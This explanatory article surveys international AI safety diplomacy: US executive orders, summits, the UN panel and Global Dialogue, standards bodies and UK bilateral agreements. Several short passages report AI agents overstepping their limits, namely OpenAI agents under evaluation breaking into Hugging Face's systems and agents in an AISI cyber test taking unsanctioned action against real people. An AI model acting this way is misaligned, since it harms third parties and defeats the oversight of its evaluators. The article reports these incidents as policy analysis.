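# International engagement on AI safety: how governments cooperate and promote rights-affirming AI abroad

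## What governments do abroad about AI, and where "rights-affirming" comes from

International engagement on AI safety is the work governments do with each other, and with companies and researchers in other countries, to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) beyond their own borders. It covers treaties, joint declarations, technical standards, shared tests of AI models, and the conditions governments set when they sell, finance or donate AI systems abroad.

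Governments cooperate on AI because models cross borders more easily than the power to regulate them does. A company in California can release a model to customers in Nairobi and Jakarta on the same day. If it also publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that the model runs on), anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. The company's home government has legal power over it but sees little of what people abroad do with the model, while a government whose hospitals or banks rely on the model can see that use but has no power over the company. Someone in a third country may use the same model to attack both. No state can inspect every model that its people use or that others may use against them, so each depends partly on what other states learn and are willing to share.

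### Forms of engagement

Bilateral engagement involves two governments, which often record what they agree in a memorandum of understanding, a document that states intentions and is normally not legally binding. Multilateral engagement involves three or more states, as in the United Nations General Assembly or the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In a multistakeholder body, companies, researchers or civil society groups take part alongside governments. Examples include ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and many of the committees that write technical standards.

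The texts that come out of these meetings differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and signing it is not enough. In an October 2024 account of its AI policy, President Joe Biden's White House reported signing the first multilateral treaty on AI, a Council of Europe framework convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Nearly everything else in this field is non-binding, including General Assembly resolutions, summit declarations, memoranda and companies' voluntary commitments. Officials still cite these texts in later negotiations, and a government that ignores one it signed loses some credibility. But no court will enforce them, and a new government can abandon them without breaking any law.

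Much of the diplomacy concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. The frontier moves with every release, so a government that wants to regulate these models needs a fixed test, and the United States has used two. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Federal Register text of Biden's Executive Order 14110, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well (or would after easy changes) at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. President Donald Trump's administration chose a narrower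 test. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified benchmarks of their cyber capabilities alone.

AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced models and study their risks, do most of the technical work. Biden's administration set up the US institute inside the Department of Commerce, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced it at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in 2023. By October 2024, according to the White House, the institute had begun testing major new models before their release, under agreements with two leading developers. It had no power to block a release. The administration had also announced a network of institutes from several countries, due to launch in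 San Francisco that November.

### Section 11 of Executive Order 14110

The phrase "rights-affirming" entered US policy through section 11 of Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies but does not bind foreign governments, and a later president can cancel it. In the order's statement of principles, Biden committed the government to promoting AI safety "with other nations, including our competitors". Section 11, headed "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", gave agencies specific tasks to pursue that aim.

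| Part | Task | Who led | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11(a)(i) | Expand engagement with allies and partners | Secretary of State | None |
| 11(a)(ii) | Establish an international framework for AI's risks and benefits | Secretary of State | None |
| 11(b) | Promote global technical standards | Secretary of Commerce | Plan within 270 days; report to the president 180 days after the plan |
| 11(c) | Promote "safe, responsible, and rights-affirming" AI abroad | Secretary of State and the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) | Two documents within 365 days |
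| 11(d) | Protect critical infrastructure from cross-border AI risks | Secretary of Homeland Security | Plan within 270 days; report to the president 180 days after the plan |

Engagement with allies under 11(a)(i) was to be largely one-way. The State Department's main job was to improve their understanding of existing and planned American AI policies in bilateral, multilateral and multistakeholder settings. The provision also covered "international collaboration", but only in general terms.

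For the international framework, Biden told the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those US companies had already made. In July 2023, several leading developers had promised the White House, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release. Diplomats had little else to offer as an example, since Congress had passed no law on frontier models that other countries could copy. In the same clause, Biden went beyond voluntary commitments and told the Secretary to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations". The clause set no deadline and named no product, so it is hard to say what would have counted as completing the work. It also has the Secretary coordinate work under subsection (e) of section 11, which doesn't exist because the section ends at (d).

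The standards work in 11(b) was more concrete. A consensus standard is a technical document in which experts from companies, governments and universities agree how to name, measure or test something. Buyers write standards into contracts and legislators write them into laws, so a country that helps shape a standard early also influences products it will never inspect. Biden suggested that the plan cover terminology, data handling, ways to verify that a system is trustworthy, and risk management. The work had to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within Commerce.

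Two of these assignments, the engagement with allies in 11(a)(i) and the standards work in 11(b), applied only "outside of military and intelligence areas", so neither gave diplomats a mandate to raise targeting in war or surveillance by intelligence services. The clause on the international framework lacks those words. The exclusion matters for rights because these are among the uses of AI most likely to hurt people. The Biden administration handled them separately, through a National Security Memorandum on AI and a political declaration on military AI, which 56 nations had endorsed by October 2024, according to the White House.

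In section 11(c) of the order, Biden asked for two documents, a playbook for AI in development work and a global research agenda. The order defines many terms, including "integer operation", but not "rights-affirming". It uses "rights-respecting" for the government's own use of AI at home and "rights-affirming" only for AI abroad. "Affirming" may require more than "respecting", or the drafters may simply have varied their wording. The playbook's writers were to adapt the NIST framework to local conditions, with human rights listed alongside social, technical, economic, governance and security conditions. An official in 2023 therefore had a goal and a reference document, but had to look to international human rights law to work out what "rights-affirming" required.

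Section 11(d) covers critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. The Department of Homeland Security was to work with allies on failures that result from building AI into these systems and on deliberate attacks that use AI. Its plan had to encourage operators in other countries to adopt the safety guidelines it was writing for American operators. The later report to the president focused more narrowly on cross-border risks to infrastructure in the United States.

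A year after the order, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. The international results it listed included a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, adopted unanimously with over 100 co-sponsors, including China. This is the administration's own assessment, and "completed" mostly means that an agency published a document or started a programme, which is little evidence of any effect abroad. NIST and Homeland Security had written their engagement plans and were due to report in late January 2025 on what they had done under them.

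### US policy since January 2025

By then Trump had revoked the order. He did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. He also told two advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled texts, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The revocation ended the departments' instructions under section 11, but the General Assembly resolution stayed in place because it was never solely a US measure.

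The main statement of US policy is now *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented it as the national strategy in October 2026. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, described the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. Another law firm, Davis Polk, counted over 100 recommended actions in a client note also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, with about 16 of them in Pillar III, the plan's international part.

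The stated aim of Pillar III, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online archive's copy of the full text, is to turn America's lead in AI into "an enduring global alliance". The means are mostly commercial and protective:

- The Department of Commerce is to gather industry proposals for full-stack export packages, bundles of chips, data centre equipment, models and applications, for countries willing to join the alliance.
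- Allies are to match US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If they supply what American firms may not, the administration would consider secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods that other countries make with American technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, is to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons.
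- Laboratories with federal funding are to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government is to work with allies so that other countries do the same.

Pillar III also discusses international bodies, including the United Nations, the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The administration complained that too many of their efforts had favoured "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It proposed to stay in these bodies and argue harder. In *Trump's Bold AI Action Plan Leads to Questions of Implementation*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America doubted that the State Department still had the staff to do this, pointing to recent firings in the offices that handled technology diplomacy.

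Pillar III refers to "American values" and "shared values" but does not use the words "human rights". Elsewhere, the plan asks NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, on which Biden had based both the standards work and the playbook.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Yet Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration alongside 91 countries and international organisations, after declining to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Washington seems willing to sign some non-binding texts but opposed to any body with authority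 over American developers. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, fits that reading. Under its voluntary scheme, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and Trump expressly ruled out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing. The order has no counterpart to section 11 and gives no department a task involving foreign governments. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a September order also changed the government's name for the technology.

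### Three aims under the word "safety"

Governments that discuss AI safety with one another may have any of three aims, and they often don't say which.

One aim is to prevent catastrophes too large for any country to contain, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Everyone is exposed to these, so a government with this aim has reason to cooperate with its rivals as well as its friends. It will want test results and warnings to be shared widely, even with countries it distrusts.

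Protecting people's rights starts with the individual, such as an applicant denied a benefit by a faulty system or a protester identified by a camera. The person's own government may be responsible, and it may also be an ally or a good customer of the country that supplied the system. Older systems can cause harm too. Police can misuse a ten-year-old face recognition program, which an institute that tests only frontier models will never examine.

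National security is about protecting one state from others. Governments pursuing it favour alliances over universal bodies and secrecy over publication. Export controls on chips and the classified benchmarks of Executive Order 14409 both serve national security.

The aims partly overlap. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon serves both catastrophe prevention and national security, which helps explain why both administrations wanted such tests. The Action Plan also retains some concern for rights within its security work, since CAISI is to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points.

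In other cases a government has to choose. Telling the Chinese government how to recognize a dangerous capability in a model might lower the risk of a disaster but also reduce the United States' lead. Selling a friendly government a system that can track its citizens may strengthen an alliance but harm those citizens. Rights advocates want assessments published so the people affected can contest them, while security officials tend to classify them.

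The choice is easy to miss when officials use one word for all three aims. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the debate "from safety to opportunity". Less than four months after the New Delhi speech, Trump assigned the National Security Agency to decide which AI models are dangerous enough for the government to examine before release.

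## Choosing where to negotiate

A government that wants other states to act on AI has to choose its negotiating partners early, because a venue's membership limits what it can produce. The government can approach one state, gather a few that already agree with it, wait for the next international summit, go to the United Nations, or send experts to an organisation that writes technical standards.

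| Venue | Who sits at the table | Speed | Legal force | Technical depth | Handling of secrets | Legitimacy with states that build no frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other state | Two governments, often with their AI institutes | Weeks to months | Usually none, though a treaty is possible | High if both have experts | Good | Low, since they have no say |
| Like-minded group, such as the G7 | A few invited governments | Months | Usually none | Varies with the members | Fair | Low |
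| AI summit | Dozens of governments, plus companies and researchers | One deadline every 6 to 16 months | None | Low in declarations, higher in commissioned science | Poor | Moderate |
| United Nations | All 193 members, or 15 in the Security Council | Usually years | None for General Assembly resolutions on AI; Council decisions and ratified treaties can bind | Low in plenary, higher in expert panels | Poor | High |
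| Standards organisation | National standards bodies and experts, many from companies | Often about three years per standard | None until a law or contract adopts the standard | High | Poor | Moderate, since most may join but few can afford to send experts |

Secrecy and legitimacy are the hardest qualities to combine in one venue. Two security agencies can compare how a model performed in a classified cyberattack test, but a hospital regulator in Accra has little reason to trust a result it can't see. The right venue therefore depends on the problem. A government that learns of an unpatched flaw in banking software needs a partner that can keep quiet and answer within days. For a government that wants buyers everywhere to demand the same safety test, a standards body is more useful. Governments that buy face recognition systems will give little weight to a rule on police use of them unless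 they helped write it.

### The AI summits

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI, as did the European Union. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no founding treaty, permanent staff or fixed membership, so each host chooses the guests and the agenda.

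This let the British government start quickly, but it also let the subject change. Bletchley hosted an "AI Safety Summit", while France held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The wider agenda gave more countries a reason to attend but left less room for the dangers of frontier models. In Paris, fifteen months after founding the series, the British government joined the United States in refusing to sign the main statement, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

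The most durable product of the summits is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, commissioned by the governments at Bletchley. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). No government has to sign the assessment's conclusions, which may be why it has outlasted changes in the summits' agenda.

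Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). It will take place sixteen months after the New Delhi summit, the longest gap so far. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the date, wants developing countries to take part fully and rule-making to be better connected to science and practical use. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations, and the government has set aside nearly 6 million francs, as ICTjournal reported in *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The co-hosts include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The summits began outside the UN and are now moving closer to it, which may please developing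 countries more than the US government.

### The G7 and the G20

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. A different member leads it each year. Its small size helped it agree on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through the Hiroshima Process. At the 2026 summit in Évian, France, leaders met AI executives and discussed child safety and sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). France also invited partner countries, but guests have less influence than members, and neither China nor any developing country is a member.

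The G20 includes both leading AI powers, along with India, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the African Union. The United Kingdom leads it in 2027. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that he would make control of AI central to the 2027 discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

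A G20 president chooses what leaders discuss, but leaders' declarations normally need everyone's consent. The American delegate at the same Council meeting opposed any new global structure for AI. So the British plan probably has a better chance of agreement if it is limited to technical measures, such as a common way to report incidents or describe test results, than if it requires leaders to create an authority.

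### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their mandates.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They summarise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as needed, but don't test models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the report commissioned at Bletchley, chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

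Most of the delay in creating the panel was political. Governments decided to create it in September 2024, then took eleven months to agree on its terms and almost six more to appoint its members. The members published their first report less than five months later, on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the American share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but it may be too late to act by the time that evidence exists.

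The members worked even faster after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It could publish quickly partly because its findings don't need UN approval.

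The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's delegate called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

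The Global Dialogue's formal output was a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw. Two of these were that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Almost any government could accept both, and neither obliges anyone to act, but the Assembly had asked only for a summary at this stage.

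The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of holding talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. A government that wants to influence either body should therefore have its proposals ready before May.

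### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The 15-member Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026, France convened a Council meeting on AI where three company heads spoke: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", ABC News reported. Amodei asked states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

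These executives know the technology well, but their companies would also be bound by the rules they requested and might hope to shape them. Their request for outside limits is still notable. Miliband took it as an admission that governments can't rely on the companies to prevent disaster.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold a veto in the Council, and their replies left little room for a binding decision. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force other countries to take sides, and urged states to promote open-source models. China supports a global framework in principle, but the open release it promotes makes some controls harder.

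### Standards organisations

Formal standards bodies do slower and more detailed work. The main one for AI is Subcommittee 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each national standards body has one vote, and much of the expertise comes from companies. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also writes AI standards.

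International standards are voluntary, but trade law can give them force without a new treaty. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards.

In July 2024 NIST, the US measurement agency, published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, which Biden had ordered the year before. The plan ranked subjects by how urgently the world needed a standard and how mature the science was, and listed terminology and risk management among those ready for work. It left most of the drafting to companies and private standards groups, as American policy usually does. Federal agencies were to contribute research and experts and work with partners abroad. The Trump administration has revoked the order behind the plan, but it still has a reason to keep sending people to standards meetings because it worries about Chinese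 influence on face recognition standards.

The main obstacle to setting standards for frontier AI is that the science is immature. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers evaluation methods underdeveloped and argues that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not only the model. A standard for testing models alone, begun today, might be out of date before it was published.

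*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. It reports that companies don't know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance, and that differing rules encourage firms to look for the most convenient regulator. Google's charitable arm funded the study, and large technology firms benefit from simpler rules, but the confusion hurts small companies too.

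### American objections to global governance

The Trump administration made its fullest statement against the UN's role on 12 February 2026, when it insisted on a recorded vote on the AI panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

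The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not on technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Eight days later in New Delhi, Kratsios added a practical objection, saying that AI can't bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", AFP reported. He instead offered other governments "real AI sovereignty", which meant building their own systems on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

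Spain's delegate, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied in the Assembly that AI makes states depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, defended a fair role for developing countries in shaping AI governance. The British delegate backed the panel but said its legitimacy would depend on trust, so its members should publish how they write reports, use evidence and settle disagreements.

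The charge of overreach is weak against the panel, which can only summarise research and may not prescribe policy. The United States also let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, as the UN General Assembly's voting record shows. The Dialogue's agenda includes human rights, one of the core missions the American delegate named. The charge is stronger against what might come next, since "common understandings" agreed in 2027 could become the starting point for rules that American companies would have to follow abroad. Central control may also be slow to correct its mistakes. But buying an American technology stack doesn't resolve the complaint about sovereignty either, since the buyer would still depend on a foreign supplier and its government.

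### Proposals for a new international AI institution

The case for a new international body begins with the weaknesses of existing efforts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the summits, standards bodies and expert networks as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a permanent UN platform one promising option alongside them. Most states also lack the means to learn from accidents elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A common institution could spare the rest from building their own, although Qiao and colleagues ask for closer links between existing efforts and do not insist on a new organisation. China launched a new body, the World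 AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026.

Opponents answer that a strong institution would need the consent of the powers it restrains, and that a weak one would do little more than hold meetings. Some advocates of strict control don't want to wait for that consent. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, responded to the UN meetings by asking every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and shut unsafe ones out of its market. A government could pass the laws demanded in Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, without a treaty, though a small country that shuts out a supplier may hurt itself more than the company.

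Nuclear inspection is the most familiar model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and several proposals would have a similar agency monitor the advanced chips used to train AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collects the usual criticisms of the comparison: AI has uses across the economy, private companies develop it, experts disagree about its dangers, and software is hard to detect. Inspectors can't count copies of an AI model the way they can weigh uranium. Chips are easier to find, but knowing where they are doesn't reveal what a company trained on them.

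International control was politically difficult even for uranium. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled fissile materials and monopolised all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme to preserve American dominance, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because negotiators can learn what to avoid from a failed plan, and an ambitious one can widen what they are willing to discuss.

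Civil aviation offers a less intrusive arrangement. States agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. National authorities then certify their own airlines and aircraft, and the agency audits those authorities. A government can keep out planes from a country whose supervision it distrusts. A similar arrangement for AI would leave inspection to national authorities, which might ease American fears about sovereignty. But officials can stop a plane at an airport, whereas anyone can download a model. Regulators also know far more about why planes fail than about why AI models do. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's September announcement that aviation and medicine offer useful practices such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, but warned that these may not be enough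 for more autonomous agents.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the closest precedent for the UN's AI panel. Both assess published research, but governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want science that fits political reality, scientists need freedom from political pressure, and an institution loses authority if it fails to balance the two. The AI panel leans towards independence, which makes it quick but leaves governments free to ignore it.

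Climate science also differs from AI in its evidence and timescale. Researchers can measure the atmosphere themselves, but AI companies hold much of the best information about frontier models, and the General Assembly gave its AI panel no power to demand it. The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete a full round of reports, and several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time.

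### Signs of a poor choice

The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. How much a US absence matters depends on the subject. Other countries can agree on training for African regulators without Washington, but they can't arrange access to unreleased models in California without it. A government's attendance also proves little by itself, as Kratsios's speech to the Security Council showed.

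Duplicated work is harder to see because each meeting looks busy. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) records that the ITU held its own AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva on 10 July 2025, during a conference that drew participants from around 170 countries. A year later the UN opened its Global Dialogue in the same city, in the same week as two other large digital policy events (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). In 2027 the second Dialogue is in May and the Geneva summit is in June, during a G20 year devoted partly to AI. A foreign ministry with one AI specialist can't prepare properly for all of them. The two global scientific assessments overlap as well. Bengio leads the Bletchley report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it appears.

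The drafts of United Nations resolution 79/325, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), show how negotiators dilute a text. In June 2025 the second draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The third draft stated that the resolution "does not touch" military AI. By 17 July the fourth draft limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue themselves to the non-military domain, and the Assembly kept that wording. As a result, the panel's mandate excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse, subjects on which many states wanted independent advice. The narrower mandate may have helped the resolution pass without a vote.

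Scientists who seek consensus can dilute a text too. Salvaggio (2026), *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with those of the OECD and the EU. It finds that the panel's 40 experts settled on wording that leaves out the people who design and train the systems, even though elsewhere the experts name design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The wording matters because legislators copy definitions, and a law that doesn't mention developers is a poor basis for holding them responsible.

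## Writing an AI safety agreement between two governments

An AI safety agreement between two governments is often only a page or two long. Britain and Canada have written three such texts. In January 2024 they agreed a memorandum on compute, the processing power that AI developers and researchers need. That May they announced a partnership on safety research, centred on their AI safety institutes, in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). They renewed it on 13 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which covers security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. The public version of the renewal is a news announcement, so the governments may have a longer text that they have not released.

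### Purpose and legal status

The purpose clause can be narrow or broad. The British and American governments chose a narrow one for their April 2024 memorandum, which covered the research, testing and standards work of two institutes, as summarised in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), of 12 November 2026, is broader and includes AI testing alongside computing hardware, military AI, research funding, quantum technology and biotechnology. A broad text gives more ministries a reason to support it, but the people who test dangerous models then compete with data centre projects for the same officials' time. Canada's partnership with Britain is closer to the narrow kind.

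Human rights appear in none of these published texts. An official who wants a partnership to cover police use of face recognition, for instance, would have to add a provision on it.

Governments nearly always make these agreements non-binding. A treaty would be harder for a successor to drop, but it takes longer to negotiate and goes before parliament in both countries, and the testing methods it described might be out of date by then. Drafters signal that an agreement is non-binding by writing "Participants" instead of "Parties" and "intend" instead of "shall". It is safer to state this outright as well. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to conclude one. The Norwegian and British ministers included such a statement, as did the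 British and Canadian departments in their compute memorandum (UK government, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, 2024). Neither of the two published safety texts has one.

### Agencies and information

An agreement should name the offices that will do the work, so that someone is accountable for it. Britain and Canada named the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Britain and Norway named AISI and AI Norway for testing, the two countries' cyber security agencies, two defence units, and one ministry on each side to coordinate. The British-Norwegian approach is better for a broad agreement, because an official in Oslo who gets no reply from one office knows which ministry to call.

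The information clause covers material that varies widely in sensitivity. Testing methods are the easiest to share, since institutes already publish many of them. Unpublished results are harder to share because they may contain company secrets. An institute that tests a model before release does so by agreement with the developer, who can restrict what the institute passes on. The British and American governments therefore limited sharing to what contracts and national laws allow. When AISI announced the memorandum on its blog, it said the institutes would also "share model access", a promise missing from the official summary. Drafters can make results easier to share by having each institute, when it negotiates access, ask developers for permission to show results to named partner institutes.

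Britain and Canada chose "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for the most sensitive material. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They already have secure networks, vetted staff and rules on who may see what, so Britain and Canada don't need to build new channels. But researchers without security clearance can't read what is sent this way, and outsiders can't tell whether anything is sent. Norway is not a member, so Norwegian and British ministers routed advice on cyber security through the two countries' national cyber agencies.

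None of the published British texts with Canada, Norway or the United States specifies who must warn whom if a test goes wrong. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". If the people affected had been in Canada, AISI would have found nothing in the published partnership about whom to contact or how quickly.

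### Staff, evaluations and standards

Staff exchanges pass on knowledge that is rarely written down, such as how to tell a model's failure from a flaw in the test. The two sides have to settle who pays the salary, what clearance the visitor needs and which company information the visitor may not see. In May 2024 Britain and Canada promised to "put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments. More than two years later they were "exploring staff exchanges", which looks like a step back. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone moved between the two countries' institutes in the meantime.

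Institutes can each run the same evaluations and compare results, which helps catch mistakes, or divide the evaluations between them, which costs less. They must also choose which models to test. The British and American governments promised "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", a modest goal that needed no developer's permission. Britain and Canada have so far agreed only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" between themselves, although both also test with other members of the International Network of AI institutes.

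Their clause on standards is more ambitious than in 2024, when the two governments agreed to exchange information about their standards work. They now plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. If that leads to formal mutual recognition, a company that passed a security audit in Toronto would not have to repeat it in London. The governments have not yet said which practices they mean or where they will develop the standards.

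### Money, duration and review

Britain and Canada stated in their compute memorandum that it carried no financial obligations, and they left resources and timing to be decided later. Norway and Britain made their cooperation subject to "available resources". Ministers prefer such wording because they can't promise money their parliaments haven't approved. But the wording means joint work must compete with each institute's domestic tasks for resources.

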